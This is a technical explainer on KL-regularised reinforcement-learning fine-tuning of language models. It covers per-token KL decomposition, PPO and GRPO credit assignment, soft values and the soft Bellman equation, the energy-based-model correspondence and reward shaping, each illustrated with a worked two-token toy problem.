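# Token-level value decomposition in KL-regularised reinforcement learning for language models

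## One reward for a whole response, many token choices

Token-level value decomposition turns one reward for a whole piece of text into separate scores for its tokens (words or parts of words). It belongs to the theory of fine-tuning large language models by reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A response usually gets a single score once it is complete, but the model chooses its tokens one at a time. The decomposition connects that score to the individual choices for a widely used training objective, which is the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

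### The objective

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. To write a response, a program samples one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until an end-of-sequence token comes up or the response reaches a length limit. If x is the prompt and y = (y_1, …, y_T) is the response, the probability of the whole response is a product of next-token probabilities:

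π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Developers also keep a frozen reference policy, π_ref, to measure how far the policy being trained has moved from it. In the usual pipeline, the reference is either a copy of the model taken after it was trained to imitate human demonstrations or the original pretrained model (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*).

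The reward R(x, y) is a number assigned to a finished response. It can come from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt and gives higher scores to the kind they prefer. For mathematics or code, it can come from a verifier that checks the answer. In *OPPO* (2026), a paper on token-level credit in reasoning, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, with no reward before the response is finished.

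Pushing up the reward alone tends to go badly, because a reward model is only an approximation and a policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give this as the reason for a penalty that keeps responses plausible under the reference. The objective is then expected reward minus β times that penalty:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

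KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, define it as an average log-ratio over responses that the tuned policy itself produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The KL divergence between the tuned policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the tuned policy closer to the reference.

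Suppose there are only two possible outcomes. The reference gives each a probability of 1/2, and the tuned policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, KL = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. (Swapping the two policies gives 0.511, so the order matters.) Let the likelier outcome have reward 1, the other have reward 0, and β = 1. The reference then scores 0.5 on the objective, and the tuned policy scores 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532. A policy that always produces the good outcome scores 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307, which is lower than the reference. At β = 0.1, that policy scores higher than the tuned one, with 0.931 against 0.863. The best policy under this objective generally still leaves some probability on worse responses.

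*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps a KL penalty against a frozen reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, drops both the penalty and the reference model because the reference and the model being trained did not fit together in the memory of two H100 processors. The decomposition assumes the KL penalty, so it does not carry over unchanged to training without it.

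### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a decision process, with states, actions available in each state, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. Shen and colleagues describe text generation in these terms. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all tokens so far, and an action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, so it is deterministic. (For an agent that uses tools or web pages, the environment also affects the next state, as in Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*.) The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is R(x, y). Because every response ends, later rewards don't need to be discounted, so a reward counts the same however long the response is.

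The same task can be described more coarsely, with the prompt as the only state and the entire response as one action. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a contextual bandit. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that standard practice mixes this description with the token-level one. Developers learn the reward as if a response were a single action, then run an optimiser that works token by token. Brown and colleagues note that without discounting the two descriptions give the same objective, so the same policy is best under both. However, the coarse description has no way to represent the value of a partial response.

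This can all be worked out by hand in a toy problem where every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference policy gives each option a probability of 1/2 regardless of what came before. The rewards are 2 for AC, 0 for AD, and 1 for both BC and BD, with β = 1. For comparison, an example tuned policy picks A with probability 0.6, C after A with probability 0.9, and C after B with probability 0.5. This policy is not the optimum.

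| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| AD | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| BC | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| BD | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The reference policy's average reward is 1. The tuned policy's is 0.54 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.48, and the objective subtracts the tuned policy's KL from this.

### The penalty splits by token

The reward comes as one lump, but the KL penalty does not have to. Write s_t for the prefix before token t. Then

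log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t))

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t))]

The first line holds because the probability of a response is a product and the logarithm turns products into sums. The second line, the chain rule for KL, follows from averaging both sides of the first over responses from π. Term t depends only on the prefix and the next token, y_t, so later tokens don't affect its average. Averaging over y_t with the prefix held fixed gives the KL between the two next-token distributions.

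In the toy problem, the KL penalty for the first token is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.020. The penalty for the second token is 0.368 after A, as calculated above, and zero after B. The tuned policy chooses A with probability 0.6, so the total penalty is 0.020 + 0.6 × 0.368 ≈ 0.241. Calculating the penalty directly from the four response probabilities in the table gives the same total. The objective is 1.48 − 0.241 = 1.239 for the tuned policy and 1 for the reference.

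The weight is 0.6 because the prefixes in the chain rule come from the tuned policy's responses. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) stresses that the prefixes always follow the distribution that comes first in the KL. Measuring the per-token KL terms along the reference model's responses, where A appears half the time, would give a sum of 0.204, which is not the KL between the policies.

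It also means that the per-token penalties, although they add up to the full penalty, depend on one another. Raising the probability of A also raises the expected penalty on the second token, even though the probabilities after A have not changed. Tang and Munos found that popular training code misses this dependence. It computes a KL loss at each token and follows the gradient with the prefixes held fixed, which captures at best part of the gradient of the full penalty. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang et al., 2026) derives the missing term for its own method of steering a frozen model. The term multiplies the effect on the current token's probability by the log-ratios of all the tokens that follow. The paper proves that leaving it out matters little for small steering interventions, but makes no such claim for large ones.

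### Values, advantages and credit

The reward has no counterpart to the chain rule. The reward of 2 for AC doesn't show how much is due to A and how much to C. The usual tools for dividing the reward among tokens are three averages, which Shen and colleagues define for a policy π as follows.

The value V^π(s) is the average reward still to come when π continues from prefix s. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same average with the next token fixed to a and all later tokens sampled from π. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is positive when token a leads to more reward, on average, than a token sampled from π at that prefix.

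Under the reference policy of the toy problem, the value is 1 before any token, 1 after A (the average of 2 and 0) and 1 after B, so A and B each have an advantage of zero. Only the tokens after A have nonzero advantages, +1 for C and −1 for D. A token's advantage depends on the policy that will finish the response. Under the tuned policy, the value is 1.48 at the start and 1.8 after A, so A has an advantage of +0.32.

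*OPPO* gives a useful way to see advantages as shares of the reward. Choosing a token determines the next prefix, so with a terminal reward each token's advantage is the change in value it causes. When these changes are summed along a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value at the start. For AC under the reference, the shares are 0 and 1, which sum to the reward of 2 minus the starting value of 1.

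However, nobody knows these averages for a real model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes credit assignment as "determining which actions are responsible for observed rewards". The two best-known training methods handle it quite differently.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates a value for every prefix. In the account of Shen and colleagues, each token receives a small reward of −β times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives R. A separate network, the critic, learns to predict the remaining reward from each prefix. A token's advantage is the difference between what happens and what the critic predicted, smoothed over several steps. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one round. Because the token rewards include the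 KL penalty, the critic predicts reward minus future KL penalty under the current policy. The critic must be about as large as the policy, and it becomes unreliable when rewards are sparse.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the result. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) treats this as the only real difference between the two methods. Suppose a group in the toy problem contains each of the four responses once. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so both tokens of AC get +1.41, both tokens of AD get −1.41, and the tokens of BC and BD get 0. A is therefore credited in one response and penalised equally in the other, although its advantage under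 the reference is 0.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO must assign credit uniformly in this way when the reward is on the output alone, and they call this a credit assignment failure. That label is perhaps stronger than their derivation supports. They also show that the reward of a sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the action value of each token in it, and that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token leaves the average update unchanged. In the group above, the credit and blame for A cancel. So, leaving aside GRPO's normalisation, uniform credit gives the right update on average, even though it is wrong in nearly every single response. These errors make the updates noisy, especially when a long response has one decisive step. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment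 with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) still starts from the complaint that a shared advantage leaves open how strongly each token should count.

Better estimates of the ordinary advantage would reduce the noise, but they would not determine whether to favour A, because that depends on the later choices and their KL penalty. If the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while C and D remain equally likely, the average reward stays the same, but the KL penalty of 0.020 lowers the objective from 1 to 0.980. If the policy already picks C after A 90% of the time, the same change raises the objective from 1.216 to 1.239. To give A a fixed score, we would have to assume the best later choices and subtract their KL penalty, which is how the soft value of a prefix is calculated. Can the single reward be divided among the tokens so that choosing each token well, one prefix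 at a time, gives the best whole response?

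## The soft value of a prefix

A token's score must account for the expected reward the best policy could still obtain after it, minus the KL penalty on the remaining tokens. This quantity is the soft value of the prefix ending in that token, written V*. One can find V* by solving the problem for whole responses and then deriving the token probabilities, or by working backwards from the last token. Both methods give the same values.

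### The best distribution over whole responses

Ignore the tokens for now and treat a response as one choice. The objective from the previous section, written as a single average, is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Now take the reference probability of every response, multiply it by exp(R/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

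Z(x) = E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(R(x, y)/β)]

This is the tilted distribution, and Z(x) is its normaliser. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). If we substitute this for R in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy and the second is zero only when π = π*, so the tilted distribution π* is the unique optimum and its score is β log Z(x). Any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π*.

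*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states this result for any context and any set of outcomes. The context can be a prompt with whole responses as outcomes, or a prefix with single tokens as outcomes. The backward calculation below uses the single-token version. Zhang measures the penalty from the policy that generated the training data, which need not be a frozen reference, but the algebra is the same.

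### From responses to next tokens

Any distribution over whole responses determines the probability of each next token. This probability is the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the decomposition this way, using only the chain rule of probability.

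Under the tilted distribution, the probability that a response begins with prefix s is

π*(s|x) = π_ref(s|x) · E_ref[exp(R(x, y)/β) | s] / Z(x)

Here E_ref[· | s] is an average over the completions that the reference model would write from s. The soft value of an unfinished prefix is β times the logarithm of that average:

V*(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R(x, y)/β) | s]

For the bare prompt this equals β log Z(x), the best score that any policy can reach. The soft action value Q*(s, a) is the same expression with the next token fixed to a. If a ends the response, nothing remains to average over and Q*(s, a) is simply R. Otherwise it is the soft value of the longer prefix. Dividing the probability of the longer prefix by that of the shorter one removes Z(x) and gives

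π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by a factor that depends on how the token changes the soft value. The soft value is computed by exponentiating rewards before averaging them, which gives a prefix credit for good completions that the reference policy rarely generates.

### Backwards from the last token

The same values can be calculated without using the distribution over whole responses. Let r(s, a) be the reward at one token. If the reward is terminal, r(s, a) is zero for every token before the last. A finished response has a soft value of 0 because no rewards remain.

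Suppose we already know the best policy from every prefix that is one token longer than s. Choosing token a at s is then worth

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s')

where s' is s with a appended. This leaves out the KL cost of choosing a itself. What remains is to pick a distribution p over next tokens that maximises

Σ_a p(a) Q*(s, a) − β KL(p ‖ π_ref(·|s))

This is the whole-response problem again, with tokens in place of responses and Q* in place of R. Zhang's lemma therefore gives the same formula for π*(a|s) as before, and the best attainable value at s is

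V*(s) = β log E_{a∼π_ref}[exp(Q*(s, a)/β)]

This equation and the one for Q* together form the soft Bellman equation. Without a KL penalty, the ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum of Q* over actions. The soft version replaces the maximum with a smooth function that also depends on each action's probability under the reference policy.

The two calculations of V*(s) agree because both give the same value for exp(V*(s)/β). The backward calculation averages exp(Q*/β) over the next token, and each of those terms is already an average of exp(R/β) over all the ways the text can continue after that token. Averaging one token at a time gives the same result as averaging over whole completions.

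The token probabilities also multiply to the right answer:

π*(y_1|s_1) · … · π*(y_T|s_T) = π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_t (Q*(s_t, y_t) − V*(s_t))/β) = π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x, y) − V*(x))/β)

The intermediate soft values cancel, as ordinary values do in a sum of advantages, leaving the reward minus the soft value of the prompt. The right-hand side is the tilted distribution. Reweighting by most other token scores does not recover this distribution. For example, Zhang notes that reweighting each next token by its ordinary advantage recovers it only in special cases.

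This equation is easy to solve for text generation. In general reinforcement learning, a process can revisit a state and run forever, and Blondel and colleagues point out that the usual proof of a unique solution then needs a discount on future rewards. Because a prefix only gets longer and a response has a maximum length, a single backward pass gives the solution explicitly. They also note that rewards earned before a prefix do not affect the next choice, since they multiply the weight of every continuation by the same factor.

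### The toy problem solved

In the two-token problem from the previous section, β is 1, every token has a reference probability of 1/2, and the rewards are 2 for AC, 0 for AD and 1 for both BC and BD. Starting at the end,

V*(A) = log((e² + e⁰)/2) = log 4.195 = 1.434

V*(B) = log((e¹ + e¹)/2) = 1

V*(x) = log((e^1.434 + e^1)/2) = log 3.456 = 1.240

The probability of A under the optimal policy is 0.5 · exp(1.434 − 1.240) = 0.607. After A, the probability of C is 0.5 · exp(2 − 1.434) = 0.881. After B, both tokens keep their reference probability of 0.5.

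| Response | Reference probability × exp(R) | Share of the total, 3.456 | Product of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.847 | 0.534 | 0.607 × 0.881 |
| AD | 0.250 | 0.072 | 0.607 × 0.119 |
| BC | 0.680 | 0.197 | 0.393 × 0.5 |
| BD | 0.680 | 0.197 | 0.393 × 0.5 |

The third column comes from tilting whole responses and the fourth from choosing one token at a time. They agree, apart from rounding.

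A and B both lead to an average reward of 1 under the reference, but A has the higher soft value because the policy can still make C more likely. After A, the optimal policy has an average reward of 2 × 0.881 = 1.762 and a KL penalty of 0.328, so the soft value is 1.434. After B, deviating from the reference can't increase the reward, so the optimal policy has no KL penalty and the soft value is 1.

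The example policy from the previous section chooses A with probability 0.6 and then C with probability 0.9, and scores 1.239. Its KL divergence from the optimum is 0.0012, which accounts for the whole shortfall from 1.240. It chooses A slightly too rarely and C slightly too often.

Blondel and colleagues prove that the derivative of V*(x) with respect to the reward at a token is the probability that the optimal policy reaches that token. A small increase in the reward for AC therefore raises V*(x) by 0.534 times the increase, while the same increase for AD raises it by only 0.072 times the increase.

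### What β does

Three values of β give quite different solutions to the same problem.

| β | V*(A) | V*(B) | V*(x) | Probability of A | Probability of C after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.050 | 1 | 1.025 | 0.501 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 1.434 | 1 | 1.240 | 0.607 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 1.931 | 1 | 1.861 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

As β grows, the soft value falls towards the average reward under the reference. For large β, it is approximately that average plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β. After A, the rewards are 2 and 0, with mean 1 and variance 1, so the approximation at β = 10 is 1.05. Zhang gives an exact formula for any β, in which the soft value is the average reward plus β times the KL divergence of the reference from the optimum. For the prompt in the toy problem at β = 1, the average reward is 1 and the KL term is 0.240.

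As β falls to 0, the soft value rises towards the best reward that the reference can reach from the prefix. The gap is roughly β · log(1/q), where q is the probability that the reference reaches that reward. After A, the best reward is 2 and q = 1/2, so at β = 0.1 the soft value is about 2 − 0.1 · log 2 = 1.931.

Even a very small KL penalty changes which policies are optimal. Without one, a policy that always writes the same best response is optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that better exploration or a better reward would not cure it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the objective would still penalise any probability on the second-best response. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which maximising a reward made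 the text less fluent or less varied. The tilted distribution, by contrast, keeps the reference's proportions among responses with equal rewards, however small β becomes. If two responses tie for best and one is three times as likely as the other under the reference, the same ratio holds under the optimal policy. At β = 0, any split between them is equally good.

### Rewards for right and wrong answers

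The formula becomes simpler when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the fraction of the reference's completions from prefix s that are correct. The average of exp(R/β) then has only two terms, so

V*(s) = β log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

With β = 0.1, a prefix from which the reference policy succeeds half the time has a soft value of 0.931. A prefix from which it succeeds only 1% of the time still has a soft value of 0.540, because the optimal policy can raise the success rate from that prefix to 99.6%. The KL penalty is about 0.456, and subtracting it from 0.996 leaves 0.540.

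The two soft values are closer together than the success rates of 0.5 and 0.01, but the optimal policy divides their difference by β before taking the exponential. If the reference policy is equally likely to choose two tokens that lead to these prefixes, the optimal policy therefore prefers the better one by about 49.8 to 1, nearly the ratio of the success rates. At β = 1, the soft values are 0.620 and 0.017, and the preference is only 1.8 to 1.

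As β falls to 0, every prefix with some chance of success has a soft value approaching 1, and the policy approaches

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · p(s') / p(s)

where p(s) is the success rate from s and p(s') is the rate after adding token a. This is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that the reference chose a, given that the response turned out to be correct. The limiting policy therefore writes exactly what one would get by sampling responses from the reference and throwing away the wrong ones.

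Korbak and colleagues describe the same construction for a hard constraint, such as a dialogue system that must never curse. The target keeps the relative reference probabilities of all acceptable text and gives all other text zero probability. (Their definition assigns 1 to text with a curse and 0 to text without one, evidently a slip, since their next sentence gives cursing text zero probability.) Sampling from the reference and discarding unacceptable text is again the simplest way to draw from this target, but it needs about 100 samples per success when the reference succeeds 1% of the time. Choosing token by token would avoid that waste if p(s) were available at every prefix.

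### Two conventions for Q

Readers who compare papers will find two different functions called Q. Both come from the same objective, because the term for one token can be grouped in two ways:

r − β log(π/π_ref) = (r + β log π_ref) − β log π

The left side is a reward with a KL penalty, which is the form used here. The right side treats β log π_ref as part of the reward and leaves a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. In the entropy form,

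Q_ent(s, a) = Q*(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s)

V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q_ent(s, a)/β)

π*(a|s) = exp((Q_ent(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

The soft value is the same in both forms. The entropy form uses a plain sum instead of an average over the reference, because Q_ent already includes the reference probabilities. In the toy problem, Q* is 1.434 for A and 1 for B, Q_ent is 0.741 for A and 0.307 for B, and both forms give V*(x) = 1.240. Blondel and colleagues use the entropy form for their main results (with β = 1) and convert to the KL form in an appendix.

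Mixing the KL and entropy forms leads to errors. For example, putting Q_ent into the KL formula counts the reference twice. If two tokens have reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the same Q*, the optimal policy should keep those probabilities, but this mistake changes them to 0.988 and 0.012. Subtracting V* from Q* in the KL form gives β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference, while subtracting it from Q_ent in the entropy form gives β times the optimal policy's log-probability.

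The entropy form also needs the reference term in the reward. Without it, if the task reward were zero, only the entropy bonus would remain, and the best policy would spread its probability evenly over all possible strings, nearly all of which are gibberish of the maximum length. With a KL penalty and zero reward, the best policy is the reference itself.

### Earlier forms of the idea

These equations are older than large language models. Their closest precursor in control theory is the linearly solvable decision process, which *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* credits to Todorov. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* uses a version in which the system has passive dynamics, the way it would move without control. The agent chooses its own probabilities for the next state and receives the state's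 reward minus the KL divergence of those probabilities from the passive dynamics. For text, the passive dynamics are the reference model.

The name comes from a change of variable. Writing the soft Bellman equation in terms of exp(V*/β) instead of V* removes its logarithms and exponentials of the value, leaving a weighted sum over next tokens with weights π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β). *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a neuroscience paper, starts from environments in which each action leads with certainty to a different next state, as appending a token to a prefix does. The agreement between the whole-response and backward calculations also has a counterpart in control. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* presents a theorem that choosing controls step by step is equivalent to choosing one distribution over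 entire trajectories.

Reinforcement learning researchers derived similar equations using entropy. According to Blondel and colleagues, Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy in 2008 to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Several 2017 papers, including Haarnoja and colleagues' paper introducing soft Q-learning, established that finding the best policy is equivalent to solving the soft Bellman equation. In 2019, Geist and colleagues extended the theory to a wider class of penalties.

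Korbak and colleagues applied the probabilistic reading to language-model fine-tuning. They assume that rewards are never positive, so exp(R) can serve as the probability of a yes-or-no event O for a given response. For example, if R is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, O is the event that it is inoffensive. With the reference model as the prior, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over responses conditional on O, which is the tilted distribution at β = 1. (Dividing the rewards by β first extends this to other values of β, and subtracting a constant from every reward to make them all negative leaves the optimum unchanged.) The training objective is then a lower bound on the log-probability of O, and the gap is the KL divergence of the policy from the posterior. Statisticians call maximising such a bound variational inference.

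From this they conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term makes a model degenerate, whereas methods that minimise a divergence to a target distribution work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, so the good results come from minimising the divergence. This is a good argument for treating the choice of target and the method of reaching it as separate questions. It is a less convincing argument against reinforcement learning, since they treat a response as a single action and remark that language models have no notion of state. If prefixes are treated as states, the same posterior has values, action values and a Bellman equation.

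Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β, and that it does not explain why Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The tilted distributions show a similar pattern when β is large enough to keep them near the reference. The gain in average reward is then approximately the standard deviation of the reward times the square root of twice the KL. This may be part of the explanation, but it applies to the optima for different values of β, and a model in the middle of training is not at the optimum for any β.

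### Any energy-based model is a next-token model

Although the optimum is known in closed form, we still need to train a model because the normaliser Z(x) is infeasible to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens to sum over. A model that scores whole sequences and defines probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score is called an energy-based model. The tilted distribution is one, with R/β + log π_ref as its score. Such models are easy to define but hard to sample from. Autoregressive models are easy to sample from because they generate one token at a time.

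Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, had already trained a next-token policy to imitate a reweighted reference model. Their data were strings of 30 binary digits, each containing a fixed pattern. They first trained an ordinary autoregressive model on the strings, then reweighted it with a second factor that raised the probability of sequences with certain global features, including the presence of the pattern. Finally, they trained a new next-token policy to match the reweighted model. With only 500 training strings, the final policy produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the initial model, on average across the tests. With 20,000 strings, the initial model was already good and the gain almost disappeared. Their training minimised the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from J,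 so the method is related to KL-regularised reinforcement learning but is not an instance of it.

Blondel and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026, prove that the correspondence between the two kinds of model is exact. Their mapping takes token rewards r to next-token scores q (logits, in the usual term) by adding the soft value of the next prefix:

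q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_q(s')

V_q(s) = log Σ_a exp(q(s, a))

At an end-of-sequence token, q equals r. The relation between q and r is the soft Bellman equation in the entropy form with β = 1. Subtracting the same soft value from q recovers r, so every set of token rewards corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores, and both define the same distribution over responses. Computing the rewards from the scores takes work proportional to the vocabulary size times the response length. Computing the scores from the rewards, which reinforcement learning needs, takes work that grows exponentially with the length.

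A trained network will only approximate the right scores. The paper shows that if every score at every prefix is within ε of its correct value, and responses have at most T tokens, the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the target is at most 2Tε. The proof bounds the error at each token by 2ε and sums these bounds using the chain rule for KL. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 20, which is too large to guarantee that the policy is close to the target.

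But the bound is also loose when errors are small. The KL at one token is also at most ε²/2, because a second-order expansion expresses it as half the variance of the error, and an error between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε². In the same example, this gives 0.05 for the whole response. The harder requirement is uniform accuracy. The scores are soft values divided by β, so at β = 0.1 an error of 0.01 in a score corresponds to an error of only 0.001 in a soft value, and the error must stay that small even at prefixes that almost never occur. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that a Transformer can reach any desired accuracy, but the theorem requires the network's width to grow with the vocabulary.

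Their experiments are small enough to check everything exactly. One uses a vocabulary of 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, giving 4,096 possible sequences, and the other uses 4 tokens and length 8, giving 65,536. The energy-based model is a Transformer that attends to the whole sequence, and the autoregressive model is a Transformer that attends only to earlier tokens. Each was trained with either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. Both models reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. After the mapping, their scores also converged, except when the target was concentrated almost entirely on one sequence. In that case the distributions matched but the scores did not, because very different scores can all give a probability close to 1.

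These experiments fit models to a known distribution of sequences. They confirm the algebra and show that small networks can find the solution when the training loss includes every possible sequence. They do not involve a reward model or training on the model's own samples, where problems in fine-tuning usually arise.

The theorem bears on a dispute about planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that training a model to predict the next token of a given text is inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the global minimum of that training loss already accounts for the future, because each next-token score contains the soft value of everything that can follow. In the lay summary that the machine-learning conference ICML published in 2026 with *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, they even say that a model which predicts the next word perfectly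 acts as if it had planned its whole response. This claim depends heavily on the prediction being perfect. A whole-sequence model can score a finished proof by reading it, but a next-token model has to both anticipate and score, from the first line, all the proofs that might follow. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this double burden but leave open how much harder it makes the next-token scores to learn.

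## The log-ratio of two models as a per-token advantage

Computing soft values from rewards is hard, but anyone who already has the optimal policy can read the differences between them off its token probabilities. Taking logarithms in the formula for π*(a|s) and substituting for Q* gives

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = r(s, a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

The left side needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the token. The right side is the soft advantage, which is the token's own reward plus the change in soft value that the token causes. Along a response, the intermediate soft values cancel as before, which leaves

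Σ_t β log(π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = R(x, y) − V*(x)

In the toy problem, β is 1 and the soft values are 1.240 for the prompt, 1.434 after A and 1 after B.

| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | Reward − 1.240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| AD | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | −1.240 |
| BC or BD | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.240 |

A has a positive soft advantage even though its ordinary advantage under the reference is zero. The blame for D is much larger than the credit for C because V*(A) is calculated for a policy that usually chooses C.

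The sum differs from the reward by V*(x), which is the same for all responses to one prompt. Summed log-ratios can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts. Suppose a correct response has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and β = 0.1. A correct response then has a sum of 0.069 if the reference model succeeds half the time on that prompt, and 0.460 if it succeeds 1% of the time.

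### Moving reward between tokens

The identity puts a reward on every token, whereas the original problem has a reward only at the end. Both lead to the same optimal policy, by an old result on reward shaping. Shaping means adding bonuses for progress, which can speed up learning but can also lead the learner astray. An agent that earns a bonus for every step towards a goal, with no charge for steps away from it, can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one kind of bonus is always safe:

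r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. The agent earns no net bonus by going back and forth between states, because leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it. It has also been proved that other bonuses may change the best policy, and ruling this out requires knowing more about the decision process.

For text with a KL penalty, adding the bonuses leaves the optimal policy unchanged if Φ is 0 for finished responses. The bonuses along any response then add up to −Φ(x), so the total reward of every response to the prompt shifts by the same amount, which cancels when the tilted distribution is normalised. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, although Ng and colleagues count it as equally harmless. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, and in the toy problem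 it would raise the probability of C after A from 0.881 to 0.982.

The soft advantage is the terminal reward shaped with Φ = V*. Under this shaped reward, every prefix has a soft value of 0, because the average of exp(soft advantage/β) over the reference's next tokens is 1. A policy that weights each token by its immediate shaped reward alone is therefore optimal for the whole response. Dividing the terminal reward among the tokens in this way requires V*, which already determines the optimal policy.

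Many other divisions have the same optimal policy. Here are three for the toy problem. The middle one uses a potential of 5 after A and 0 everywhere else.

| Token | Terminal reward | Arbitrary potential | Soft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0.194 |
| C after A | 2 | −3 | 0.566 |
| D after A | 0 | −5 | −1.434 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.240 |
| C or D after B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, C has a large negative reward although the optimal policy chooses it 88% of the time. The objective allows this. For text, any two ways of dividing the same total reward among the tokens are shapings of each other. Each prefix has only one history, so we can define Φ(s) as the difference between the rewards that the two divisions have accumulated by s. The shaping bonus at each token then turns one division into the other.

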